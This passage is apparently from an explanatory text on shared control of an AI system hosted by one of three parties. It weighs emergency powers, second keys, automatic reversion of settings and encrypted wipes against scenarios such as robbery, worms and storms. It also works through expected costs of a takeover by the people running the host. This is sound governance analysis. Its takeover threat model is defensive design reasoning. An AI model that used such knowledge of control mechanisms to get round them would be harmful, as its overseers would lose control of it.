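Suppose the three parties adopt all of this. A can act alone for 12 hours, but only to disconnect or stop things. Each command takes effect only after another party or the outside recorder has stored its log entry. Anything irreversible needs a second key. After 12 hours, the settings the parties last approved together return automatically unless B or C has agreed to an extension.

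The intruder at two in the morning is still manageable, because cutting the outside connections stops the copying. Other emergencies become harder if B and C do not answer:

| Emergency | What A can do alone | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robbers are carrying off the servers | Switch them off, but not wipe them | The robbers get the model |
| A computer worm is spreading through hospitals, and the AI could write a repair | Nothing useful, because A may not start new work | The worm spreads for hours |
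| A fault in the consent software rejects valid keys | Stop the system | Nobody can authorise the repair |
| A storm cuts off B and C for three days during an intrusion | Disconnect for 12 hours | The old settings return and the intruder gets back in |

Encryption can make a wipe during the robbery reversible. If the parties encrypt the model and B and C keep what is needed to recover the key, A can erase its own copy of the key at once. The robbers then have useless disks, and the parties can restore the model later, although A now has to trust B and C to help it recover.

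The storm case is harder. The parties could require two of them to agree before anything A stops is restarted, which would keep the intruder out. But A could then stop the system and keep it off for as long as one of the others was unreachable or sided with A. The parties have to choose which risk to accept. They should probably let the old settings return if hospitals depend on the system, but they might prefer to keep it off if the main danger is theft.

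Whether the tighter rules are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely an abuse is. Suppose full control of the system is worth 1,000 to whoever runs A, sanctions are capped at 200, and reviewers punish nine in ten failed attempts. If the old clause gives an attempt a 0.6 chance of success, the expected gain is 600 and the expected punishment is 72. If the new rules cut that chance to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 100 and the expected punishment rises to 162, which is enough to deter the attempt.

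Suppose also that in any year there is a 2% chance that the people running A would attempt a takeover if they could expect to gain from it, and that a successful takeover would do 10,000 of harm. The expected loss under the old clause is then 120 a year. If the new rules make the parties mishandle one emergency every twenty years, losing 1,000 each time, that adds an average of 50 a year, and the deposits add 30. The expected loss under the new rules is therefore 80 a year, which is lower than under the old clause but would be higher if the chance of an attempt were below about 1.3% a year.

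Nobody can measure that chance to within a percentage point. A, as the host, will also think it is lower than B and C do, and either of them would do the same in A's place. The three are more likely to agree on strict rules if they write them before deciding whose data centre will hold the machines.
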